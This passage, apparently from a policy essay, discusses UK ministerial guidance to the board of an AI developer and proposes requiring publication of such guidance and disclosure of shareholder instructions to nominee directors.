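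UK law therefore gives ministers a reason to advise rather than command, but no reason to keep their advice secret. The exemption covers published and private letters equally. Secrecy mainly helps a minister whose advice is really an order, whereas publication helps one whose advice is genuine, because it shows that the board was free to refuse openly.

Parliament could use that difference by limiting the ministerial exemption to guidance that the minister publishes within, say, 30 days, which would make disguised orders riskier. The rule would need exceptions for national security and for commercial secrets such as the abilities of an unreleased model, and ministers would be tempted to stretch them. It would still not cover the nominees. The developer could cover them without waiting for Parliament, by requiring in its articles that any director who receives an instruction from a shareholder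 show it to the whole board before the vote.
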